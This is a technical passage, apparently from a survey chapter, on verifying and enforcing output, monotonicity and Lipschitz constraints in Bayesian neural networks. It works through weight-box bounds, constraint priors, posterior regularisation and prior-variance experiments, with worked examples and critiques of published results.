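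The mean can also satisfy a constraint that no sample satisfies. For example, suppose the output must lie between 2.5 and 3. If the sampled outputs are 1 and 4.5 with equal probability, their mean is 2.75, which is within the interval.

If an output cannot be negative, as with a probability, and a share $P$ of the sampled networks keeps it above $a$ throughout a region, then its mean is at least $aP$ throughout that region. For example, if 80% of the networks give the correct class a probability above 0.9 throughout the region, its average probability there is above 0.72, even if the other 20% give it a probability of zero. Since 0.72 is more than 0.5, the averaged prediction is correct across the region.

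### How a Lipschitz bound limits uncertainty

Suppose every sampled network is $L$-Lipschitz and equals a known value $y_1$ at $x_1$. At distance $d$ from $x_1$, every sampled output lies within $Ld$ of $y_1$, so the standard deviation is at most $Ld$. It reaches this limit if half the networks rise from $y_1$ at slope $L$ and half fall at slope $-L$. If the value at $x_1$ is uncertain, the limit becomes the standard deviation of that value plus $Ld$.

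The standard deviation can't exceed half the range of possible outputs, so more known values tighten the limit by narrowing that range. In the earlier example with $f(0) = 0$, $f(1) = 1$ and $L = 2$, $f(2)$ must lie between $-1$ and 3, so its standard deviation is at most 2. Adding monotonicity halves the range and lowers the limit to 1, but monotonicity without the Lipschitz bound gives no limit.

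Whether this reduction in uncertainty is justified depends on where $L$ came from. A heater with limited power can't warm a tank faster than a certain rate, so a model of temperature over time can use that rate as $L$, and the narrower error bars reflect real knowledge. But people often choose $L$ to obtain certified radii or to stabilise training, and the true function may be steeper.

Suppose the true function is $5x$, every sampled network satisfies $f(0) = 0$, and the Lipschitz bound is $L = 2$. At $x = 0.5$ the true value is 2.5, but no sampled network can output more than 1, so even a 99.9% interval excludes the truth. With noisy data this failure is not visible, because the mismatch can be explained as measurement noise. As data accumulate, the posterior can then concentrate on the functions that fit least badly, and its intervals narrow around a wrong answer. The slopes between data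 points can show that $L$ is too small, but they can't show that $L$ is large enough in the gaps between those points.

One remedy is to treat $L$ as uncertain. The limit on the standard deviation is then $d\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[L^2]}$. If $L$ is 1 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, the limit is $3.3d$, compared with $d$ when $L$ is always 1. In classification, any multiplier applied to the scores before softmax is included in $L$, so multiplying the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by 10 allows ten times as much disagreement between samples.

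### Estimating the share of safe networks

The simplest way to check the whole-function reading is to draw sampled networks, run an ordinary verifier on each, and count how many pass. If 299 independent draws all pass, then with 95% confidence at least 99% of the networks in the distribution obey the rule. The number of draws needed does not depend on how many weights the network has.

Wicker and colleagues (2023) object that such a bound holds only with a stated confidence, which may not be enough in safety-critical settings. But high confidence takes relatively few draws, since 1,375 successful ones give 99.9999%. A more practical difficulty is that the draws must be independent, and successive samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo usually are not. Each verification can also be slow, and a timeout must count as a failure.

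The 2020 method of Wicker and colleagues gives a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ with no such chance of error. $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the posterior probability of the set of safe weights, so the method finds part of that set and adds up its probability:

1. Draw a set of weights and build a box around it, with sides proportional to each weight's standard deviation.
2. Pass the input region and the weight box through the network together, to bound every output that any input and any weights in the box could give.
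3. Keep the box if all these outputs are safe.
4. After many draws, add the probabilities of the boxes kept, without counting overlaps twice.

The second step uses interval or linear bounds, as for classical networks, but the weights now vary too, so each layer multiplies pairs of uncertain numbers. The smallest and largest values of each product always occur at ends of the two ranges, so computing interval bounds requires checking only four combinations per product. In a collision-avoidance test, linear bounds took about five times as long to compute as interval bounds.

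An example from Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, is small enough to work through:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(w_2\,\text{ReLU}(w_1 x)\big),$$

where both weights are standard normal, the only input is $x = 1$, and the output must not exceed 1. The rule fails only if both weights are positive and their product exceeds 1, so the exact $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 94.8%. The box with both weights between $-1$ and 1 is safe and contains 47% of the probability. Since lowering a weight can't make this network unsafe unless the other is negative as well, and ReLU removes that case, the box from $-3$ to 1 in both weights is safe too. It contains 71%. Two more boxes, each with one weight between 1 and 3 and the other between $-3$ and 0, raise the total to 86%.

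### Why the boxes have to grow

When there are many weights, a small box contains almost none of the probability. A box that extends three standard deviations either side of the mean contains 99.7% of the probability for one weight, but only about 7% for 1,000 weights. Adding more boxes of the same size hardly helps, because it would take exponentially many of them. Enlarging the box works much better. At 4.05 standard deviations, it contains 95% of the probability for 1,000 weights. However, a larger box produces looser output bounds, so it is more likely to fail the check.

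Batten and colleagues therefore enlarge each box step by step until the check fails. In a second version, they use the gradient to extend the box further in directions that should not make the output less safe. For one CIFAR-10 image, this raised the lower bound from 36.5% to 97.8%.

They also found an error in the code behind Wicker and colleagues' 2020 results. The code merged the verified ranges for each weight separately, then multiplied the probabilities of the merged ranges. Suppose two weights are independent standard normals, and the safe boxes are the squares where both lie between 0 and 1 or both lie between 1 and 2. The boxes have a total probability of 13.5%. The faulty calculation gives 22.8%, the probability of the whole square from 0 to 2, which includes two unverified corners. The method is sound, but the published bounds were too high.

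The table shows the corrected average lower bounds on $P_{\text{safe}}$, in per cent. The first four networks classify handwritten digits and the last classifies CIFAR-10 images.

| Hidden layers × units | Change allowed in each pixel | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
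| 2 × 50 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Convolutional | 0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

The weights in these networks vary less than the word "Bayesian" suggests. In all the digit networks except the one with 50 units per layer, the weights have standard deviations of about 0.00001, so the sampled networks are nearly identical. The convolutional network has fixed weights in its convolutions, and its result allows no change to the image, so the result measures only how well the method handles the variation in the remaining weights.

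The 2023 paper adds an upper bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$, computed by finding weight boxes in which every network breaks the rule and subtracting their probability from 1. An adversarial attack helps find these boxes, because a single input at which every network in a box fails is enough to count that box.

Wicker and colleagues applied both bounds to 40 collision-avoidance networks over 1.8 million input boxes. They report that $P_{\text{safe}}$ was above 98% in 74% of the boxes and below 5% in another 21%. These figures are inconsistent with the paper's stated settings. Each network has more than 1,000 Gaussian weights, and the bounds used five weight boxes extending 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean. For 5,000 weights, the size the paper gives, five such boxes contain less than a millionth of a percent of the probability. Even for 1,000 weights they contain less than 0.01%,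 which is too little to prove either result. The same calculation rules out the paper's bounds for image networks with Gaussian weights. The error in the 2020 code would inflate results in this way, but Batten and colleagues examined only that earlier code.

### Bounding the mean over a region

The weight boxes can also give a lower bound on the posterior mean output. To compute it, one multiplies each box's probability by the lowest output that any of its networks gives in the region, multiplies the remaining probability by the lowest possible output (0 for a class probability), and adds the results. This bound is useful only if the boxes contain most of the probability, so it has the same problem with large networks.

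The functional Lagrangian, a method from 2021, avoids boxes but cuts off each weight's distribution at a few standard deviations. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) notes that it also handles random inputs. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) calculates that, for a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, cutting at three standard deviations keeps only 0.1% of the posterior, so the certificate does not apply to the rest.

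Adams and colleagues instead average over the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. This works for Gaussian weights without cutting anything off, because the average of a ReLU has an exact formula. If a unit's input is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average output is

$$\mu\,\Psi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\psi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\Psi$ is the Gaussian distribution function and $\psi$ its density. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$ this is 0.70, although the largest possible output is infinite. After each layer, the method replaces the resulting function with upper and lower limits made of linear pieces, so that it can continue to the layer before.

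On a robot-arm dataset, the new method certified a range 0.97 wide for the mean output of a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The functional Lagrangian gave a range 2,716 wide, even with the weights cut off at three standard deviations. With three hidden layers of 256 units, the new method's range was 69 wide, far too wide to be useful. Splitting the range of each layer's values into more pieces tightens the result, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of units.

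The problem is much easier if the final system averages a fixed set of sampled networks. In *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) bounded each sampled network's output over the region and averaged the bounds. They also trained with a likelihood that accounts for the worst nearby input. This gave certified robust accuracies of up to 75% on handwritten digits for changes of 0.1 in each pixel, and up to 50% on CIFAR-10 for changes of 1/255.

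A certificate for the average of sampled networks covers only those samples, so drawing new ones requires a new check. Averaging the networks' separate bounds can also give a loose bound, because each network may have its worst output at a different input. For example, on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, the functions $x$ and $-x$ average to $0$, but their separate bounds average to a range from $-1$ to $1$.

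All these tests checked the outputs in a region, not monotonicity or a Lipschitz bound. In principle, the weight boxes extend to both. A box counts as monotone if the derivative is nonnegative for every input and all weights in the box, and as $L$-Lipschitz if the product of each layer's largest norm over the box is at most $L$. For $f_w(x) = wx$ with $w$ normal with mean 0.5 and variance 1, the weights from 0 to 5 form a monotone box that contains 69% of the probability, almost exactly the true probability that $f_w$ is nondecreasing.

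## Output constraints in Bayesian networks

Checking sampled networks shows how many obey a rule but doesn't increase that number. The main way to increase it is to change the prior so that it gives more probability to weights that produce outputs obeying the rule.

### Positive, negative, local and global constraints

Yang and colleagues define an output constraint using a set of inputs $C_x$ and, for each input $x$ in it, a set of outputs $C_y(x)$. A positive constraint requires the output at $x$ to be in $C_y(x)$, and a negative constraint requires it not to be. The constraint is global if $C_x$ is the whole input space and local if it is only part of it.

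"Global" here refers only to coverage, so the toy rule $xy \ge 0$ is a global output constraint although it never compares two outputs.

In principle, every positive constraint is also a negative one, since allowing some outputs forbids all the others. Yang and colleagues distinguish the two because an expert usually knows only one of them, and because networks are scored differently under each. They wrote their rule that outputs near $x = 0$ must lie between 2.5 and 3 as a negative constraint, which forbids outputs of 2.5 or less and of 3 or more.

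They also allow a probabilistic constraint, which gives a target distribution of outputs at each input. A network satisfies it if the divergence between its predictions and the target is at most $\varepsilon$. A referee of the paper by Yang and colleagues objected that this $\varepsilon$ is a different quantity from the tolerated failure probability in the ordinary definition, because a divergence can exceed 1. The published version still uses one symbol for both and limits both to between 0 and 1.

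### Scoring the network at sampled inputs

The first of their two priors multiplies an ordinary weight prior $p_f(w)$ by a score for obedience:

$$p_C(w) \propto p_f(w)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_g\big(f_w(x_t) \mid x_t\big).$$

The inputs $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are a random sample from $C_x$, drawn once before inference begins. To evaluate the prior for some weights $w$, the program runs the network at each of these inputs, scores each output and multiplies the scores. Each additional constraint adds more factors to the product. The resulting prior can replace the usual one in any inference algorithm, and Yang and colleagues' results on toy problems looked much the same with every algorithm they tried.

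The choice of $p_g$ depends on the rule. If an expert knows a few possible values $y_1, \dots, y_K$ for the output, the score is a mixture of Gaussians centred on them,

$$\sum_{k} \omega_k\, \mathcal{N}(f_w(x);\, y_k, \sigma^2),$$

where the weights $\omega_k$ add up to 1 and a smaller $\sigma$ makes the rule stricter.

For a classifier, the score is a Dirichlet density proportional to $\prod_i p_i^{\alpha_i - 1}$, where $p_i$ is the probability the network assigns to class $i$. Allowed classes have $\alpha_i = \gamma$ and forbidden ones have $\alpha_i = \gamma(1-c)$, with $\gamma \ge 1$ and $c$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$, each forbidden class contributes a factor of $p_i^{-c}$.

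A negative constraint in regression uses an exponential score. Suppose an output is forbidden when it meets all of the inequalities $g_1 \le 0, \dots, g_l \le 0$. The score is then

$$\exp\Big(-\gamma\prod_{i} s\big(g_i(x, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $s$ is a smooth switch that goes from 1 to 0 as $g_i$ changes from negative to positive. To forbid the band from 1 to 2.5, one sets $g_1 = 1 - y$ and $g_2 = y - 2.5$. An output well inside the band scores about $e^{-\gamma}$ and one well outside scores about 1. The narrow rule needs two such scores, one for outputs that are too low and one for outputs that are too high, because no output is both.

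Two of these scores are mathematically awkward. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior Regularized Bayesian Neural Network Incorporating Soft and Hard Knowledge Constraints*, object that the constant needed to make the prior a proper distribution is hard to calculate and may not even exist. For the exponential score, this is less serious than it sounds. The score approaches 1 instead of 0 far from the band, so it is not a probability density over all real outputs. But it never exceeds 1, so multiplying a proper weight prior by it still gives a function with a finite integral.

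The Dirichlet score can cause a real failure. With $\gamma = 1$, reducing a forbidden class's probability from 1% to 0.01% adds $4.6c$ to the logarithm of the score, and every further reduction by a factor of 100 adds as much again. The prior therefore keeps rewarding greater confidence. Consider a two-class network whose score for the allowed class is $z = b\,\text{ReLU}(ax)$, with standard normal $a$ and $b$ and all $T$ samples at $x = 1$. For positive $a$ and $b$, the logarithm of the constrained prior is at least

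$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + b^2) + cT\,ab$$

plus a constant. Once $cT$ reaches 1, this no longer falls as $a$ and $b$ grow together, so the total is infinite. With $c = 0.5$, two samples are enough. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by using bell-shaped activations, whose outputs are bounded. Someone who applies the same score to a ReLU network may not notice it.

### The number of samples sets the prior's strength

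The Gaussian score makes it easy to calculate how strongly the prior counts against the data. Suppose the rule gives one value, $\sigma$ is 0.1, and a network misses the value by 0.3 throughout the region. At each sampled input, this costs

$$\frac{0.3^2}{2 \times 0.1^2} = 4.5$$

log units. With 5 samples the total is 22.5, which makes these weights about six billion times less probable than weights that obey the rule exactly and are otherwise equally good. With 500 samples, the total is 2,250.

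Suppose that 50 observations each favor the network that violates the rule by 4.5 log units, or 225 in total. The data easily outweigh the rule with 5 samples but not with 500, even though the expert's knowledge is the same and only a setting in the program has changed.

Yang and colleagues describe the finite product as an estimate of a score over the whole region, but it doesn't stabilize as $T$ grows, because each new sample adds another full penalty, as an invented observation would. The value of $T$ is therefore part of the prior, and anyone using the method should report it with $\sigma$.

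Increasing $\sigma$ as $T$ grows is one way to hold the strength constant. With 500 samples and $\sigma = 1$, the total penalty is again 22.5 log units. *Output-Constrained Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yang, Lorch and colleagues, 2019), which presents an earlier version of the method, does something similar for negative constraints by averaging the violation over the samples. However, averaging penalizes small violations only weakly. If a network misses by 0.3 on 1% of the region, about five of the 500 samples fall there. Their total penalty is 22.5 log units with $\sigma = 0.1$, but only 0.225 with $\sigma = 1$.

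The same problem affects other Bayesian networks that include knowledge about functions. Ghorbanian, Casaprima and Olivier (2024) point out in *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling* that the choice of evaluation points affects the balance between prior and data in methods that do inference directly on functions.

Using few samples also leaves gaps. In an evenly spaced grid over the eight features of the clinical data, 500 samples would allow little more than two positions per feature. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method learns a rule only as well as the samples cover it, and that the computation grows with the number of inputs and the size of the region.

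### A version to learn once and reuse

The first prior has to run the network at every sampled input each time an inference algorithm evaluates the weights. The second does this work in advance. It adjusts the parameters $\lambda$ of a weight distribution $q_\lambda(w)$ to maximise the probability of an allowed output,

$$\Pr_{w \sim q_\lambda}\big(f_w(x) \text{ obeys the constraint at } x\big),$$

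over inputs drawn from $C_x$. For a probabilistic constraint, it minimises the divergence from the target distribution instead. Closed-form approximations to the network's predictions make the optimisation practical. The finished distribution can then serve as the prior for any number of datasets without further scoring.

For ordinary constraints, this objective does not keep the prior broad. A distribution concentrated on a single set of weights that satisfies the constraint would score perfectly, even though it would leave no uncertainty about outputs outside the region. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors* (Sam, Pukdee and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by adding a penalty for moving away from the ordinary prior. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues also set the strength of the learned prior partly by hand, shrinking its variances by a factor of 30 to 40 before using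 it.

### What the experiments found

The clinical task is to predict whether a patient in intensive care needs treatment for low blood pressure. Besides the rule about creatinine, blood urea nitrogen and urine output, a second rule requires treatment when lactate is high and bicarbonate is low. With the Dirichlet prior, rule violations fell from 78.3% to 13.6%, and test accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.6%.

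Yang and colleagues had removed all patients covered by the rules from the training data, so the ordinary network had no data from that region. This tests whether a rule can replace missing data, but reveals little about its effect when the data are present. The 2019 version tested both cases on an earlier form of the task, with the rule that a mean blood pressure below 65 requires action. Violations fell from 11.7% to 3.9% with the covered patients removed, but only from 13.2% to 12.6% with them included. (The paper's table appears to have these two headings swapped, judging by its text and by which column lacks training violations.) Yang and colleagues regard this as proper Bayesian behaviour, since enough data should outweigh a prior, but it means that a safety rule's protection can disappear when the data contradict the rule.

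A second experiment from 2019 shows a larger loss in predictive performance. The network predicted a person's shoulder angles from recorded movements, and the prior ruled out angles beyond those seen in the recordings. On noisy test data, the probability of such an angle fell from 18.4% to less than 0.001%, but the root-mean-square error rose by two thirds, from 7.3 to 12.1 in the paper's units. The likelihood of the test data also dropped sharply. The table's caption nevertheless describes predictive performance as similar.

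In their recidivism experiment on fairness, Yang and colleagues replaced demographic parity with a target probability for each person, as they had in their simulated hiring task. There, members of one group needed a skill of 0.8 to be hired and everyone else needed 0.2, so the fairness constraint contradicted the data. On the real recidivism data, the ordinary network predicted a high risk of reoffending more than three times as often for African American defendants as for others. The constrained network predicted high risk at almost equal rates for the two groups, but it was less accurate. These figures come from the training set, so they don't show how either network would treat new defendants.

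In the credit-scoring experiment, the training data contained few examples of young adults. The constraint was that rejected applicants should be able to reverse the decision by making a feasible change (recourse). The constrained network reduced the change these applicants needed to make.

The prior is soft in all these cases, so it doesn't rule out violations. Yang and colleagues considered giving zero probability to weights that violate the constraint, but found such priors numerically unstable, especially for gradient-based methods. They suggest discarding the networks that violate the constraint after inference instead. In a toy problem, all 100 particles from an ordinary Bayesian network violated the constraint, so discarding them would have left none. With the constraint prior and only five sampled inputs, 4% violated it.

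This is the best argument for the method, because rejection would otherwise be hopeless and now takes little compute. The surviving networks obey the rule at the inputs where they were checked. Guaranteeing it throughout the region would require running a verifier on each network, which is feasible for 96 small ones. The toy result doesn't show how many networks would survive in the clinical task, where the rules still failed for 13.6% of predictions.

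The experiments also lack an important comparison with a program that prescribes treatment whenever a clinical rule applies and uses the network otherwise, which would have no violations. The referees of Yang and colleagues criticised the paper because it included no other constraint method and no bound on the remaining violations. One referee liked the formal definition of a constraint but called the score a soft data likelihood described in elaborate mathematical language. The meta-review nonetheless judged the approach novel and useful. The definition has probably held up better than the prior, since later papers have mostly kept it and changed the scoring more.

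### Why the product excludes monotonicity and Lipschitz bounds

The prior can't express a relation between outputs at two inputs, because each factor in the product depends on the output at only one. Four functions are enough to prove this. Two of them are the constants 0 and 1. The third rises from 0 to 1 somewhere between two neighbouring sampled inputs, and the fourth falls from 1 to 0 in the same place. At every sampled input, one of the last two functions equals 0 and the other equals 1. Adding up the logarithms of the scores therefore gives

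$$\log S_{\text{rise}} + \log S_{\text{fall}} = \log S_0 + \log S_1.$$

The first three functions are all monotone. If the prior gives them the same score, it must give the falling function that score too, so it cannot penalise the falling function without also penalising a monotone one. The same equation prevents the prior from enforcing a Lipschitz bound. If the two sampled inputs are 0.1 apart, the rising and falling functions both have a slope of at least 10 in magnitude. As long as the two constant functions keep the same score, any penalty on one of these steep functions requires an equal bonus for the other.

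Adding samples doesn't help, and neither does a different $p_g$. The factors themselves have to change. One option is to score pairs, for instance with

$$\exp\big(-\gamma \max(0,\, f_w(x) - f_w(x'))\big) \qquad \text{for } x \le x'.$$

With one input variable, 500 samples form 124,750 pairs, so the strength of an unscaled prior would grow with the square of the number of samples. The other option is to score the derivative, which needs only one factor per sampled input because a derivative already measures how the output changes between neighbouring points.

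Lorenzi and Filippone (2018), in *Constraining the Dynamics of Deep Probabilistic Models*, had scored derivatives two years before the paper of Yang and colleagues. Their factor for an increasing function is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\psi f'(x))},$$

and they set $\psi = 5$ to fit mortality counts that should rise throughout. A slope of $-1$ then costs 5.0 log units per input and a slope of 1 costs almost nothing. A flat stretch costs 0.7, although a flat function is monotone, so over 100 inputs this prior favours a steep rise over a level line by about 69 log units.

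Lorenzi and Filippone's model is a deep Gaussian process, approximated by a network with sine and cosine activations and a distribution over its weights. A referee of Yang and colleagues' paper pointed out that this is exactly a Bayesian neural network. The remark that work on global properties had concentrated on classical networks is therefore correct for the two papers it cites, but not for the whole field. Yang and colleagues described Lorenzi and Filippone's work as the closest to their own and discussed it in a separate paragraph.

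### Posterior-regularised networks

Huang and colleagues applied derivative scores to Bayesian networks in 2022, alongside ordinary limits on outputs. They write each piece of knowledge as a function that is zero when the network obeys it and negative otherwise. A lower limit of zero becomes $\min(0, y)$, monotonicity becomes $\min(0, y')$ and convexity becomes $\min(0, y'')$. They then choose the approximate posterior $q$ by minimising

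$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_q[F(w)],$$

where $F$ is the total for the sampled inputs. The first two terms are ordinary variational inference, and the third penalises violations.

With a fixed $\lambda$, this is similar to using a constraint prior. If $q$ can be any distribution, the minimizing $q$ is proportional to $p(w)\,p(D \mid w)\,e^{\lambda F(w)}$, which is the posterior for a prior with the score $e^{\lambda F(w)}$. The more important change is in what Huang and colleagues call the hard version, which gives each rule its own multiplier and raises that multiplier during training for as long as the network breaks the rule. The user no longer has to balance the rules by hand, but the multipliers now depend on the data, so they no longer represent a belief held before seeing the data.

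They tested this on a rising curve with training data from 0.1 to 0.65 and test points up to 1. The rules were a lower limit, an upper limit and monotonicity. For comparison, they extended the prior of Yang and colleagues to derivatives and tried six sets of weights for the three rules. The counts below are out of 200 test points.

| Method | Above upper limit | Output falling | Mean squared error |
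|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian network | 77 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Constraint prior, weights 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 84 | 0.036 |
| Constraint prior, weights 1, 1, 4 | 0 | 83 | 0.0083 |
| Constraint prior, weights 1, 1, 8 | 67 | 0 | 0.086 |
| Posterior regularisation | 0 | 0 | 0.0052 |

The ordinary network was already monotone. Decreases appeared when the upper limit pushed the curve down beyond the last training point, so enforcing one constraint can cause violations of another. With weights 1, 1 and 4, the average violation was only 0.0004, so the count of 83 makes the result look worse than it is.

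The comparison doesn't prove that a constraint prior cannot satisfy all three rules, because none of the six settings raised all the weights together. Posterior regularisation started with multipliers of 1, 1 and 1 and finished with 4.4, 14.4 and 6.4. A constraint prior with similar weights might have done as well, but posterior regularisation clearly avoids the need to search for them.

"Hard" also needs qualification, because the constraint cannot be met exactly. It requires the average of each knowledge function over $q$ to equal zero. Since the functions are never positive, every sampled network would have to obey the rules at the sampled inputs. But a Gaussian distribution gives some probability to every region of weight space, including regions where the network breaks a rule, so the average is always negative. The zeros in the table show that violations were too rare or too small to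 register.

In a test with real aircraft, Huang and colleagues predicted the last 15 seconds before landing from the previous 35. One rule required the altitude at each moment to be higher than the altitude three seconds later. The network produces the whole sequence in one run, so this rule restricts a single output with many components, although it resembles monotonicity. Imposing the rule as a soft constraint reduced violations from 675 to 454.

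### Rules as loss functions

In 2024, Sam and colleagues generalised the constraint prior to allow any loss $\phi$ that measures how badly a network breaks a rule. The score at each unlabelled input is $\exp(-\phi^2/2\tau^2)$. They fit a Gaussian to the resulting weight distribution and use it as the prior for later tasks. They regard the method of Yang and colleagues as a special case. The scores are still multiplied across inputs, so the result still depends on the number of inputs, but $\phi$ may contain a derivative or a comparison between groups.

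In one test, the background of each image contained a patch that matched the digit during training and misled the network afterwards. Sam and colleagues used the squared gradient with respect to the background pixels as the loss, which in effect targets a Lipschitz constant of zero in those inputs. Accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.2%, and the loss fell from 1.06 to 0.44. An ensemble of classical networks trained with the same loss as a penalty did better, with 81.8% accuracy and a loss of 0.14. The advantage of the prior is that, after training it once, one can draw many networks from it with little computation.

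Sam and colleagues also repeated the clinical task with the same two rules on newer hospital records from 13,944 patients. Before any training on labels, networks drawn from the learned prior followed the rules almost perfectly, with an average rule loss of 0.0006, compared with 0.2867 for an ordinary prior. Training on the labels removed this advantage, leaving losses of 0.1619 for the learned prior and 0.1624 for the ordinary one, a difference within the margin of error. They attribute this to the close relation between the rules and the labels. Their tuning may also have contributed, since they chose the weight of the prior by performance on validation data.

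A prior over weights normally fits only one architecture. Sam and colleagues transferred their prior to a wider network by training a new prior until its outputs on unlabelled inputs had a similar distribution to the original's. Networks drawn from the new prior had a clinical loss of 0.004, against 0.2932 for an ordinary prior. Simpler matching was unreliable. On a pendulum task, matching only the average outputs gave a rule loss of 970, compared with 180 for a prior with no knowledge.

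The learned distribution also has to represent how weights vary together. Sam and colleagues' prior lost most of its accuracy gain on the digit task when they made the weights independent. Ghorbanian and colleagues trained 100 networks on random functions from a chosen family and found that ignoring the correlations between weights did more harm than ignoring the non-Gaussian shape of their distribution.

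### Exact equations and built-in limits

Work in 2026 has moved from scoring violations towards correcting predictions. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona, 2026) treats a known equation as an observation. Suppose two outputs must add up to 10, and a sampled network predicts 4 with variance 1 and 5 with variance 4. The sum is short by 1. Conditioning on the equation divides this shortfall in proportion to the variances, so the less certain output changes more. The predictions become 4.2 and 5.8, each with variance 0.8.

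The method learns a tolerance for each equation together with the weights. On a simulated battery with eight outputs, it reduced the median violation by a factor of more than 100 for the voltage equation and more than 10,000 for the heat balance, with similar accuracy.

Two details weaken the result. After conditioning, the two outputs in the example should be perfectly negatively correlated, but Marsh and colleagues discard this correlation to save parameters. Drawing the two outputs independently then gives their sum a variance of 1.6 even with zero tolerance, so the equation holds for the averages but not for individual draws. The learned tolerance for the heat balance is also less informative than they suggest. On a logarithmic scale, its posterior (mean $-1.99$, standard deviation 1.00) is nearly identical to its prior (mean $-2$, standard deviation 1), so the data provided almost no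 information about how strictly that equation holds. Marsh and colleagues leave inequalities and nonlinear equations to future work.

*SLP-ProbHard* (2026) instead builds probabilistic models from maps whose outputs always satisfy the constraint. It uses non-negative functions for lower bounds of zero, running totals of non-negative steps for ordered outputs, and a change of coordinates for linear equations. The correction layer of Zhao and colleagues, which works for transformers as well as feed-forward networks, could do the same for linear inequalities. Such a layer enforces the constraint whatever weights come before it, so every sampled network satisfies it under any prior and any approximate posterior. The posterior mean function also satisfies it if the allowed set is convex.

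Guaranteeing that outputs satisfy a constraint does not ensure that the model's uncertainty is sensible. Suppose a layer clips outputs to between 2.5 and 3, and the raw outputs at some input are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. About 99.9% of the sampled networks then output exactly 2.5, so the model appears almost certain of a value it never learned from data. A constraint prior avoids this by favouring weights whose raw outputs already lie in the allowed range. Using both would guarantee the constraint and let the prior shape the uncertainty within that range.

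## Imposing Lipschitz bounds and monotonicity on Bayesian networks

A prior that scores outputs one at a time can't express a Lipschitz bound or monotonicity, so these properties need other methods. The main obstacle is the Gaussian prior on the weights of most Bayesian networks. It gives some probability to weights large enough to break any Lipschitz bound and to weights whose signs make the output decrease as an input increases. Data can't remove this probability, because the usual likelihoods are positive for every set of weights.

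Suppose 1,000 independent weights each have the right sign for monotonicity with probability 0.99, so each weight's mean is 2.3 standard deviations from zero. The probability that all 1,000 signs are right is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. For that probability to reach 95%, each mean would have to be 3.9 standard deviations from zero.

Weights with the right signs are sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary, as *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) notes. The toy network $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1)$ is monotone although one of its weights is negative. If its two outgoing weights are normal with means 2 and $-1$ and standard deviation 0.3, both are non-negative in only 0.04% of samples. But the function is monotone whenever the first weight and the sum of the two are non-negative, which happens in 99% of samples. Counting only the samples with the right signs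 can therefore greatly underestimate the share of monotone networks.

For Lipschitz bounds, a standard result on random matrices gives a useful estimate. Let $W$ be an $m \times n$ matrix of independent Gaussian weights with mean matrix $M$ and standard deviations of at most $s$. Then

$$\|W\| \le \|M\| + s\,(\sqrt m + \sqrt n + t)$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-t^2/2}$. For a 400 × 400 layer with $s = 0.01$ and $t = 6$, the norm exceeds $\|M\| + 0.46$ in fewer than two draws per 100 million. No bound holds for every sampled network, but one that almost never fails costs little to compute. It is only tight if the weights vary little, since $s = 0.1$ would add 4.6 instead of 0.46.

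### A smaller prior variance

The simplest way to favour flatter functions is to give the weights a narrower prior. Blaas and Roberts tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST). They trained networks with three small hidden layers on 5,000 images, using variational inference, and attacked 1,000 test images with changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel. The table gives the steepest slope they found between any two test images, measured using Euclidean distance. The "unchanged" column gives the percentage of predictions, correct or not, that the attack did not change.

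| Dataset | Prior variance | Slope, prior | Slope, posterior | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Unchanged (%) | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 2.3 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 94.5 | 23.6 | 28.3 | 3.6 |
| MNIST | 1 | 126.2 | 7.6 | 94.8 | 30.9 | 35.7 | 6.6 |
| MNIST | 10 | 13,416.7 | 32.6 | 93.3 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 18.5 |
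| FashionMNIST | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 100.0 | 2.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 83.4 | 6.2 | 16.0 | 6.9 |
| FashionMNIST | 1 | 203.3 | 12.7 | 82.7 | 8.3 | 17.1 | 19.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 20,818.4 | 32.3 | 80.5 | 8.8 | 18.2 | 17.5 |

A narrower prior reduced the network's slope under the posterior, but the data greatly weakened the effect. Multiplying the prior variance by ten scales each of the four weight matrices by $\sqrt{10}$, which increases the slope under the prior about 100-fold. Between variances of 0.1 and 10, the prior slope on MNIST grew almost 15,000-fold, while the posterior slope grew ninefold. At a variance of 0.01, the prior overwhelmed the data, and the network gave every image the same prediction.

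The flatter networks were not reliably more robust. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was highest at a variance of 1. Among the non-constant networks on FashionMNIST, the attack changed slightly fewer predictions as the variance grew.

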